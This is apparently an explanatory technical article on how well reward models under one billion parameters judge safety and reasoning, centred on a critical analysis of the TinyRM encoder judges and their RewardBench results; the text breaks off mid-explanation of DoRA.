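# How well reward models under one billion parameters judge safety and reasoning

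## What a small reward model does and how it is tested

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks answers by how good they are. The answers usually come from a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model is usually also a language model, retrained to score text instead of writing it. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A reward model with fewer than one billion parameters is small by the field's standards. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, compared models of 400 million to 70 billion parameters, and no open model in their top twenty had fewer than seven billion.

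*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists several uses for reward models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training adjusts another model, the policy, to raise the scores its answers receive. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the examples that score well. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Errors in the reward model therefore spread to the systems that use it. If it scores a confident but invalid proof above a sound one, RLHF trains the policy towards confident invalid proofs, and best-of-N sampling selects them.

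"Judge" is the broader term for any model that evaluates answers, including a general-purpose language model asked which answer is better.

### Why anyone wants a small one

A reward model runs on every candidate answer. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, found that scoring a pool of answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much computation as generating the pool with a 7-billion-parameter model. The computation needed for scoring grows in proportion to the number of candidates and their length, and with the square of the reward model's width (the number of values it holds for each token). *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) gives 32 candidates per prompt as standard practice in rejection sampling, which keeps only the best-scoring answers for further training. At that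 rate, 10,000 prompts require 320,000 scorings.

If compute scaled in proportion to parameter count, a 400-million-parameter reward model would add about 5% to the compute used for generation in a setting where an 8-billion-parameter model doubles it. The real savings are probably smaller. In *Pause and Reflect* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter scorer did about as well as two 8-billion-parameter scorers at identifying which mathematical answers to trust. It cut scoring time by a factor of 1.9 to 2.3, somewhat less than the 2.7-fold difference in size.

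Far smaller scorers exist, but they rely on another model to process the text first. Ma and colleagues trained one with 1 to 30 million parameters that takes the internal states of a 7-billion-parameter generator as input. A reward model of a few hundred million parameters has a harder task when it must process the prompt and answer itself.

### Forms of judge

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. It is called pointwise because it scores one answer at a time. According to Lambert and colleagues, developers commonly build one by replacing a language model's final layers, which choose the next token, with a linear layer that has one output.

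A pairwise judge reads two answers together and picks one. Unlike a pointwise judge, it can compare a step in one answer directly with the corresponding step in the other. However, comparing every pair among 32 candidates takes 496 runs, while a scalar model needs 32. The pairwise judge's choice may also change when the order of the answers is swapped.

A generative judge generates its verdict as text, such as a score out of ten for one answer (pointwise) or the letter of the better of two answers (pairwise). It may generate reasoning first. Each token requires another pass through the model, so a judge that reasons at length can use more compute than a much larger scalar model.

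A reward model's architecture limits what kind of judge it can be. An encoder reads the whole text in both directions, so its representation of each word can draw on the words after it. A decoder reads from left to right and can generate text. Encoders can serve as scalar or pairwise judges, but writing out a chain of reasoning requires a decoder.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual training data for a scalar reward model are pairs of answers to one prompt, with a label for the better ("chosen") and the worse ("rejected"). To turn labels into a training signal, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. If the model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that $y_1$ is the better answer is

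$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the labels were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability of the labeled preference, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the reversed one. Pairs that the model already ranks in the labeled order by a wide margin therefore have little effect on training.

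The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 51.2 and 50.4 would give the same 0.69, so the model learns to rank answers to the same prompt but not how scores on different prompts should compare.

### Accuracy, chance and sampling error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer labelled better. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 0.41 and 0.40 count the same as 1.2 and 0.4. Guessing gives 50%. In a best-of-four test, the model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and succeeds only if the right one gets the highest score. Guessing achieves this 25% of the time. An accuracy of 75% on pairs is therefore equivalent to 62.5% on best-of-four, in that both are halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

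Judges lose accuracy when they compare more than two responses, and weak judges lose more. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RMB*, tested the same judges on pairs and on lists with one winner and at least two losers. On helpfulness, GPT-4o fell from 81.5% to 63.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 67.5% to 36.5%.

The safety slice of RewardBench (a slice is a part of a benchmark that tests one kind of judgment) has 740 pairs, and in 490 of them the better answer is a refusal. A judge that always preferred refusals would score 66%, so that is a better baseline for this slice than guessing.

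An accuracy also carries sampling error, because another draw of test pairs would have given a slightly different figure. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a judge that scores 80% on those 740 pairs, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 77% to 83%. The margin for the difference between two such judges is about 4 points if their errors are independent. Usually they are not, because two judges tend to fail on the same hard pairs, and counting only the pairs on which they disagree gives a more precise comparison. On small slices the margin is larger than most differences of interest. With 42 pairs and an accuracy of 65%, for example, it is 14 points either way.

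### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks account for most of the published figures on small judges.

- RewardBench, from Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 pairs in chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts on factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("Focus") and questions with several right answers ("Ties"). All but the last use the best-of-four format.
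- RM-Bench, by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, pairs right answers with subtly wrong ones, mostly from the same model, and presents each in three styles, from terse to long and formatted.
- RMB, from Zhou and colleagues, has over 18,000 pairs from 49 everyday scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness, with labels from GPT-4.
- PPE, by Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, combines 16,038 human votes between chatbot answers with 2,555 prompts that each have 32 answers of checkable correctness.
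- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from a single strong model, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

JudgeBench's scoring rule affects comparisons between prompted judges and scalar reward models. Tan and colleagues show a prompted judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time. A scalar model gives each answer the same score in either order, so its chance accuracy is still 50%.

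Developers use reward models to select outputs or train other models, and these tests are a proxy for the quality of the resulting output. The proxy is good for selection. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the answers it chose in best-of-16 sampling. The link was much weaker for training.

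### Why size might matter

A small judge could be worse than a large one because it has less capacity, meaning what a model of a given size and architecture can compute and store, however it is trained. Research on language models in general suggests three plausible mechanisms, which are still hypotheses for reward models.

A small model stores fewer facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how much each could recall. Well-trained models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact had appeared about 1,000 times in training, and closer to 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 400 million parameters holds 0.8 billion bits and one with 8 billion holds 16 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks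 together contain under 14 billion bits.

Better training does not seem to get round this limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 obscure factual questions to open models and found that accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of size, across 93 models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Newer models of a given size knew no more than older ones, although over the same period small models had become far better at reasoning and at following instructions. If that carries over to judges, the loss from small size should be most stubborn where the verdict turns on a fact. RM-Bench contains a pair of one-sentence answers about Schrödinger's cat that differ in a single word, "superposition" in one and "entanglement" in the other. No amount of careful reading settles that pair for a judge without the physics. (An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored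 them 4.48 and 4.47, a preference of 50.2%, so size is no guarantee either.)

A scalar judge also has to score a response in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps can build on one another. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, to compute the product of a long string of operations, a task much like following a set of objects through successive shuffles. Models that wrote down each intermediate result solved every length. The accuracy of models that had to answer at once dropped sharply as soon as the string was too long for their number of layers, and on the hardest version it fell to the level of guessing. Adding layers can greatly increase the size of the problems a model can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated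 that 32 layers are enough to decide whether points are connected in a network of up to 128 nodes, and that 80 layers would be enough for up to 2.1 billion nodes.

How much this limit matters for real arguments is unclear. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects many impossibility results for models that answer without intermediate steps, but they mostly concern inputs that grow without bound. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem that an L-layer model must fail at a chain of L dependent steps once the product of its number of attention heads, their dimension and their numerical precision is no larger than $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where n is the size of the problem. The theorem gives an intuition about depth but no usable limit, because for a single layer with 12 heads of dimension 64 at 16 bits, guaranteed failure starts at an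 n of around 10^65.

By contrast, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) derives that a model with L layers can carry out at least $2^{L-1}-1$ reasoning steps in one pass if it is wide enough. That would be 2,047 steps for 12 layers, more than almost any answer contains. But a small model may not be wide enough, and the paper's experiments went only up to three layers. The depth hypothesis can still be tested. If it is right, small scalar judges should lose the most accuracy on long derivations, and a generative judge of the same size should recover some of that loss because it can write its steps down.

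The remaining mechanism is coarser representation. A transformer encodes each token as a list of numbers, and it represents many more features than the list has numbers, so the features overlap and interfere. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) shows in a toy model that, where overlap is heavy, the resulting error is inversely proportional to the length of the list, so halving the length doubles the error. Real language models come close, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 compared with 1 in the toy model. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that this match does not identify the mechanism behind scaling in the network as a whole. It is a reasonable guess that small judges represent a sound argument and a nearly identical flawed one too similarly for the final layer to tell them apart.

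### Other causes of a low score

A small judge can also score badly for reasons largely unrelated to its capacity, such as poor training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of earlier open reward models mainly to preference data that were narrow in scope, machine-labelled or poorly checked. It also reports that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench descended from the same base model or used very similar training data. Such a ranking contains far fewer independent observations than entries, so it is weak evidence of how scores vary with model size.

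The base model, which is the language model developers start from, can matter more than size. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models in a controlled setup, those built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are strong at mathematics to begin with. Comparing a small reward model from one family with a large one from another is therefore weak evidence of how size affects performance, and the informative studies vary size while keeping family and data fixed.

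A small model's score also depends on how it is asked for a verdict. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) used four RewardBench 2 domains, leaving out safety and ties, to test general-purpose language models that had not been trained as judges. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 averaged 14% to 16% when asked for a rating, a ranking or a choice between pairs. Guessing would have given 25%, so at least part of the failure must come from how the model was asked. The researchers then had the model infer the instruction from the answer alone, and scored the answer by the word overlap between the inferred instruction and the real one. The average rose to 36%, above the 32% that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached with its best conventional prompt.

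The gain was uneven, though. On Focus, where bad answers go off topic, the small model's score rose from 23% at best to 66%. On mathematics it rose from 21% to 26%, which is still roughly chance. Better elicitation recovered an ability to notice irrelevance, but these figures give no evidence of a hidden ability to check calculations.

Finally, flaws in the test can distort a model's score. Lambert and colleagues note that older preference test sets cap accuracy at 60% to 70% because the human annotators often disagreed with each other. In a sample from RMB, GPT-4's labels matched human choices 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness, so a judge that agreed perfectly with people would be marked wrong on more than a fifth of the pairs. Flaws can also inflate scores, as in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which set human-written solutions against faulty model-written ones. Liu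 and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench brought no consistent improvement on newer benchmarks.

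## TinyRM: reward models of 150 and 400 million parameters

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) introduces TinyRM, a family of encoders with 150 million and 400 million parameters trained to judge pairs of answers. This preliminary workshop paper reports that the 400-million-parameter models rival models over 175 times larger on RewardBench's reasoning and safety slices. The scores are good evidence that small encoders can learn the distinctions RewardBench tests, but much weaker evidence that size hardly matters. The comparison favours TinyRM in format, training data and specialisation, and TinyRM itself improves a great deal between 150 and 400 million parameters.

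All the TinyRM models start from ModernBERT, a masked language model originally trained to predict hidden tokens in a text from the tokens on both sides. ModernBERT-base has 150 million parameters and ModernBERT-large has 400 million.

### Three ways to get a verdict from an encoder

Little earlier work covered turning encoders into reward models, so Pan tried three formats. The usual way to adapt an encoder is to condense its internal representation of a text into one vector and train a new classification layer on that vector. Pan tried this with the vector of a special token and with the mean over all tokens, but neither worked well.

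The next format labeled every token of a chosen answer good and every token of a rejected answer bad, in the hope that many labels per answer would provide a richer training signal. It also did poorly. A likely weakness is that most tokens in a bad answer are fine, so a proof with one false step would have bad labels on all its correct steps.

The format that Pan kept turns the comparison into a sentence with a gap. The text opens with an instruction such as "Which response is safer?", gives the two answers as Choice 0 and Choice 1, and ends with "The better option is choice" and a masked token. The model fills in 0 or 1. If $c$ is the number of the better answer, $x$ the instruction, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ the answers, training reduces

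$$\text{loss} = -\log P(m = c \mid x, a_0, a_1)$$

where $m$ is the hidden token. A model that gives the right number a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22, and one that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61. Pan reports that this format clearly beat the other two, but gives no figures for them. One plausible reason is that filling a gap is what ModernBERT learned to do in its original training, whereas a new classification layer starts from nothing.

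TinyRM is therefore a pairwise judge, and its loss does not require its rankings to be consistent across pairs. It could rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

The pairwise format also reduces the savings from TinyRM's small size. Pan estimates that TinyRM cuts inference costs by two orders of magnitude, but that estimate is per token. Comparing every pair among 32 candidates means reading each candidate 31 times. If compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, a 400-million-parameter pairwise judge would use about 1.5 times as much compute as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model that reads each candidate once. A knockout tournament needs only 31 comparisons and would use about a tenth as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter model, but one wrong verdict could eliminate the best answer.

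### Training data and settings

Pan trained three specialists at each size, one each for chat, reasoning and safety. At the larger size, Pan also trained one generalist on all the data.

- The chat specialists had about 182,500 pairs. HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic, supplied 161,000 of them, a set called WebGPT Comparisons 14,300, and the Skywork collection 7,220.
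- The reasoning specialists had 54,600 pairs, all from Skywork.
- The safety specialists had about 42,100 pairs, of which 15,200 came from Skywork and 26,900 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset on the harmfulness of answers.

Much of this material reflects the judgments of larger models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe the Skywork collection in *Skywork-Reward*, and the sizes of its parts match Pan's three categories. The reasoning category appears to be the part they drew from Magpie, a family of datasets in which language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. An 8-billion-parameter reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest and lowest became the chosen and rejected ones. TinyRM's reasoning specialist thus learned to reproduce the rankings of ArmoRM, which is 20 times its size and scores 97.3% on RewardBench reasoning. This is a sensible way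 to train a small model, though it relies partly on a large one. The category name is also loose, since about 30% of the Magpie pairs that Liu and colleagues selected concern tasks such as advice, planning and looking up information.

Skywork's safety pairs closely match the test. Some come from WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and compliant answers. Liu and colleagues labelled the refusal better when the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer better when it was harmless, the same rule RewardBench uses. Of the adversarial pairs, they kept only those that an earlier version of their reward model judged correctly, so a larger model filtered this part too. The rest of Skywork's safety category, judging by its size, is OffsetBias, a set of well-formed answers with specific errors that has little to do with safety.

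Pan used the version of Skywork from which Liu and colleagues had removed most of the prompts that overlap with RewardBench. In this version, 460 RewardBench prompts still share a run of more than seven words with a training prompt, down from 673. The remaining overlap probably matters little, because scores stayed virtually the same when Liu and colleagues removed every matching pair and retrained their models of 8 and 27 billion parameters.

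Each model made one pass through its data in batches of 256 pairs, so the reasoning specialists received only about 213 updates. An automated search chose the learning rate, the instruction and the number of lower layers to freeze, or leave unchanged during training. The search also covered DoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full network. Only the two reasoning specialists ended up using it.

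| Model | Training pairs | Learning rate | Frozen layers | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, chat | 182,500 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 26 | Select the best response. |
| Large, reasoning (DoRA) | 54,600 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | Which response is more correct? |
| Large, safety | 42,100 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 | Which response is safer? |
| Large, generalist | 279,200 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 | The best one for each domain |
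| Base, chat | 182,500 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 | Which response is the most helpful, relevant, and correct? |
| Base, reasoning (DoRA) | 54,600 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 17 | Select the best response. |
| Base, safety | 42,100 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 12 | Which response is safer? |

The settings follow no obvious pattern. In the best large chat model, only the top two of ModernBERT-large's 28 layers were trained, while in the best base chat model nearly everything was. The two sizes may need different settings, or many settings may work about equally well and the search picked among them more or less by luck.

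### Results

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, with its two chat slices merged.

| Judge | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM large specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM base specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| TinyRM large generalist | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
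| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 400 million | 82.8 | 38.5 | 73.4 | 64.9 |

The paper's cleanest evidence about size comes from comparing the base and large specialists, which share an architecture family and training data. Going from 150 to 400 million parameters roughly halved the error rate on reasoning (from 16.7% to 8.8%) and safety (from 21.6% to 10.7%), but cut it by only a fifth on chat. Adding parameters was therefore very effective within TinyRM, although Pan suggests that eliciting abilities a model already has may be more effective. The evidence is thin, with two sizes and one reported run for each, and Pan notes that a proper scaling law would need more models.

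The average of 86.4 for the large specialists combines the scores of three separate models, each tested only on its own part of RewardBench. Together they have 1.2 billion parameters. Only one has to run for a given comparison, so the compute is that of a 400-million-parameter model, but a system using them would have to store all three and choose which one should judge each prompt. RewardBench's category labels determine that choice, but real prompts don't have labels, and some belong to two categories at once, such as a request for code that might be malware.

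The safety score of 89.3%, or about 661 of the slice's 740 pairs, cannot come from a bias towards refusals alone. Even if the specialist got all 490 pairs where the refusal is the better answer right, it must have scored the compliant answer higher in at least 171 of the other 250, or 68%. For the base specialist, which scored 78.4%, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 36%, so it could still have a strong bias towards refusing. Pan gives no breakdown that would show whether it does.

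Pan does not name a validation set for the search over settings. If the search used RewardBench itself, the reported scores are somewhat too high, because the best of many runs owes part of its score to luck. If 20 runs were equally good and their sampling errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by 1.9 standard errors on average, or about 1.4 points on reasoning and 2.1 on safety. This effect could decide a close comparison, but it could not raise a poor judge's score to 91%.

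Pan also reports no test in which the two answers swap places, so it is unknown how often a swap would change TinyRM's verdict. The better answer cannot have been in the same position throughout training and testing, because the models would then have learned the position and scored close to 100%. If the reasoning specialist were right 91.2% of the time in each order, it would score between 82.4% and 91.2% under JudgeBench's rule, which requires the right verdict in both orders.

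### Other judges of the same size

The DeBERTa model in the table is an older scalar reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. It has as many parameters as TinyRM's large models, yet it scores 38.5% on reasoning, well below the 50% expected by chance. A model that only lacked the capacity to follow the arguments should score close to chance, so this one must systematically score wrong answers higher than right ones.

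Lambert and colleagues break down the results of an earlier evaluation, in which the model scored 34.0% on reasoning overall. It judged 4.3% of the mathematics pairs correctly. On the programming pairs, which set a working program against a buggy one, it scored 0.6% in C++ and 100% in Python. A lack of programming knowledge can't plausibly explain that combination, so the model must be reacting to some feature that goes with the wrong answer in C++ and the right one in Python. It also got all 93 pairs wrong in two sets of trick questions about following instructions.

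PairRM is more like TinyRM, since it has 400 million parameters and reads both answers together. In the tests by Lambert and colleagues, it scored 49.0% on reasoning and 40.1% on safety. It favoured compliance almost regardless of the request. It was right on 95.2% of the pairs in which the compliant answer was better, but when refusal was better, it was right on only 9% of the pairs with dangerous requests and 1% of those with offensive ones. Its training data came from general preference collections, including HH-RLHF, Reddit-based preferences and summaries.

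Reasoning scores at 400 million parameters range from under 40% to over 90%. PairRM also uses a pairwise format, so the format alone cannot explain TinyRM's success. TinyRM's training data is a more likely explanation, since it includes many mathematics and programming pairs and explicit examples of proper and improper refusals, although the two judges also have different base models. The low scores of older small judges are very weak evidence of what models of this size can do.

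### The claim to rival a model 175 times larger

Pan's claim refers to Llama3-SteerLM-RM, which has 70 billion parameters. On reasoning, TinyRM scores 0.6 points higher, but this counts as a tie because the 95% margin for such a difference is about 2 points. On safety, the larger model leads by 3.5 points, slightly more than the margin of about 3. By themselves, these figures support the word "rivals", at least for reasoning.

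But on RewardBench a scalar model scores each answer separately, while TinyRM is given both together. Pan acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and argues that practical systems can also show the judge both answers. That is a fair defence of the format, but it does not help show that the result comes from the small model's ability.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) estimate the effect of the format in *RLHF Workflow*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on the same data, once as a scalar judge and once as a pairwise one, with the order of the answers randomised in training. Seeing both answers raised reasoning accuracy from 86.4% to 94.7% and safety accuracy from 87.8% to 89.7%. According to the breakdown by Lambert and colleagues, the whole reasoning gain came from the mathematics pairs, where accuracy rose from 77.9% to 94.9%, while accuracy on code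 stayed at about 95%. A 400-million-parameter encoder may gain more or less, but an advantage of around 8 points would be much larger than TinyRM's lead of 0.6.

The training data differed just as much. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) trained the 70-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 pairs of answers that people had rated for general qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The researchers removed prompts that contained code because the raters lacked programming expertise. TinyRM's reasoning specialist trained on more than five times as many pairs, mostly about mathematics and programming.

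How much data can matter at a fixed size is clear from other models that Wang and colleagues trained from the same 70-billion-parameter base:

| Training data for the 70-billion-parameter model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 90.7 | 92.8 |
| Open Assistant | 91.3 | 59.2 | 89.9 | 76.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 94.4 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 81.2 |
| HelpSteer | 93.3 | 59.7 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

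The 400-million-parameter specialist would have led by more than 25 points on reasoning if Pan had compared it with the version trained on HH-RLHF. How well a model must score to be "as good as a 70-billion-parameter reward model" therefore depends on which version of the larger model is used.

A better comparison is the 8-billion-parameter scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained on the decontaminated Skywork data, the source of all of TinyRM's reasoning pairs and over a third of its safety pairs. That model scores 96.7% on reasoning and 92.7% on safety. TinyRM makes about 2.7 times as many errors on reasoning and 1.5 times as many on safety, even though it takes both answers as input together, uses a separate specialist for each slice and has extra safety data. The 8-billion-parameter model is a single generalist that scores answers one at a time. The two also differ in base model,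 so size may not explain the whole gap, but the gap suggests that going down to 400 million parameters still substantially reduces accuracy on these slices.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, is also a weaker comparison, because it had no special training in judging these pairs. The 400-million-parameter specialist models beat it by 6.5 points on reasoning and 7.7 on safety, which shows that training for a particular kind of judgment can matter more than a great deal of general ability.

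Pan tested TinyRM only on RewardBench, and success there may not carry over to other benchmarks. *ReasonGRM* (2025) reports that an existing 70-billion-parameter judge scores 99.1% on RewardBench reasoning but 65.6% on mathematics and 56.8% on code in RM-Bench.

### Chat

Chat is the specialists' weakest slice, but the table probably exaggerates how far they trail. Pan used a weighted average to merge RewardBench's ordinary chat slice (358 pairs) with its hard one (456 pairs). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 96.4% on the ordinary slice and 74.0% on the hard one. Counting every pair equally gives it 83.9%, compared with 93.0% in Pan's table. The 70-billion-parameter model gets 85.1%, compared with 89.7% in the table. Both of Pan's figures are consistent with giving the ordinary slice about 85% of the weight.

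If TinyRM's chat score counts every pair equally, the large specialist's 78.8% is 5 to 6 points behind the two bigger models rather than 11 to 14. Claude's average would also drop to 83.4%, below TinyRM's 86.4% instead of level with it. If Pan applied the 85% weight to TinyRM too, the specialist is still 11 to 14 points behind.

Pan suspects that ModernBERT fell short on chat because, unlike large chat models, it had not been trained extensively on conversations before becoming a judge. One epoch of supervised training on conversations from OpenAssistant raised the large specialist's chat accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. This added no parameters, so at least 5.1 points of the shortfall were not due to the model's size.

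Pan also blames a shortage of good open preference data for chat, and the results from *HelpSteer2* support this. HH-RLHF makes up 88% of the chat specialists' training pairs. Even a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF alone scored only 54.6% on the hard chat slice, compared with 80.3% when trained on HelpSteer2. The chat specialists' data included 7,220 pairs from Skywork, which matches the size of Skywork's HelpSteer2 portion, but the other two collections supplied about 24 times as many.

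### Why the generalist did worse

The 400-million-parameter specialists score 10.8 points higher on average than the generalist, which has the same architecture and was trained on the same data. The gap is 7.8 points on chat, 14.5 on reasoning and 10.1 on safety. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the generalist on chat and reasoning, and they come within a point of it on safety.

One explanation is that a small network may have the capacity to learn one kind of judgment well but not three, so that improving one makes another worse. The generalist and the reasoning specialist both trained once on each reasoning pair, yet the generalist did far worse on reasoning, so something in the joint training hurt its performance.

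The base specialists' results make a shortage of parameters a less likely explanation for the generalist's weaker performance. One specialist reaches 83.3% on reasoning with 150 million parameters, so the generalist, which reaches 76.7% with 400 million, is not too small for the reasoning pairs. Pan's three base specialists have 450 million parameters in total, only slightly more than the generalist, but they did better as separate networks. This suggests that the tasks interfere with each other during training.

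The training recipe probably contributes to the generalist's gap behind the specialists, which is widest on reasoning. Pan found that DoRA gave the reasoning specialists significant gains over ordinary fine-tuning, but the final generalist did not use it. The generalist's learning rate was also four times that of the large reasoning specialist, and it froze 5 layers where the specialist froze 12. A single model has to use one compromise setting for every task, while the search could pick the best run for each specialist separately.

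The data mixture probably hurt as well. HH-RLHF supplied 58% of the generalist's training pairs, while reasoning pairs made up 20%. A 70-billion-parameter model trained only on HH-RLHF scored 65.6% on reasoning. The dataset teaches even a model that large little about correctness, and there is no reason to expect a small model to cope better when most of its training pairs come from HH-RLHF.

Interference between tasks also occurs in much larger models. While developing their models of 8 and 27 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that adding the full set of adversarial safety pairs damaged general judgment more than it improved safety. When they selected the pairs more carefully, safety improved with almost no loss elsewhere. Pan did not try similar selection or rebalancing for the generalist.

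Pan did try to combine the specialists after training by averaging their weights. No average performed well in all three domains. This says little about capacity. If $w_0$ stands for ModernBERT's original weights and each $\Delta$ for the change that one specialist's training made, an equal average is

$$w = w_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta_{\text{reasoning}} + \Delta_{\text{safety}}\right)$$

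Averaging the weights keeps only a third of each specialist's change and combines it with a third of the changes from the other two. The specialists were also trained with different learning rates, instructions and frozen layers, so there was little reason to expect their changes to be compatible. The failure rules out averaging these specialists, but it doesn't show whether other values of the same 400 million weights could do all three jobs.

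The 10.8-point gap is best read as a loose upper limit on how much small capacity lowers a generalist's score here, since the recipe and data probably account for a good part of it. Separating these causes would require repeating the experiment at 8 billion parameters, with specialists and a generalist trained by one recipe. Capacity would be the natural explanation if the gap nearly vanished at that size, and the data mixture or the recipe would be if it stayed near 10 points. Pan did not run that test, but the 0.6-billion-parameter generalist in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series shows how much a far larger training set can help a single small judge.

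## Whether training fewer weights makes up for a small model

TinyRM's reasoning specialists were trained with DoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. Pan takes their success as a hint that small models have latent reasoning abilities, and that drawing these out may matter more than adding parameters. If that is right, small judges lose some accuracy because of how developers fine-tune them, and a better method could recover it.

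The evidence that training fewer weights makes up for a small model is weak. DoRA and related methods limit how training can change a network, but they do not change its size. They can help training find better weights, but they cannot extend what a network of that size can compute, and large models can benefit from them too. Training a small set of weights often does about as well as training all of them when researchers tune the learning rate carefully for both.

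### LoRA

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices. A matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns turns a list of $k$ numbers, $x$, into a list of $d$ numbers, $W_0x$. Full fine-tuning adjusts every entry of the matrix. Low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, keeps $W_0$ fixed and trains a correction beside it:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Here $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the correction. The developer chooses $r$, the rank, and usually makes it much smaller than $d$ and $k$. Multiplying by $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and multiplying by $B$ turns them into a change to the output. Each number determines how far the output moves along one fixed direction, so a rank 1 correction can move it along only one.

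Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the correction is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one. After training, the developer can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ and store the sum as an ordinary matrix. The merged model has as many weights as the original and runs at the same speed.

### DoRA and layer freezing

DoRA stands for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation. Each column of a weight matrix holds the effect of one input number on the output, and this effect has a direction and a length. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, measured how fine-tuning changed both in VL-BART, a model for images and text. Under LoRA, large changes in direction came with large changes in length. Full fine-tuning showed a slight opposite tendency, often changing one a good deal and the other only a little. DoRA lets training set the lengths separately:

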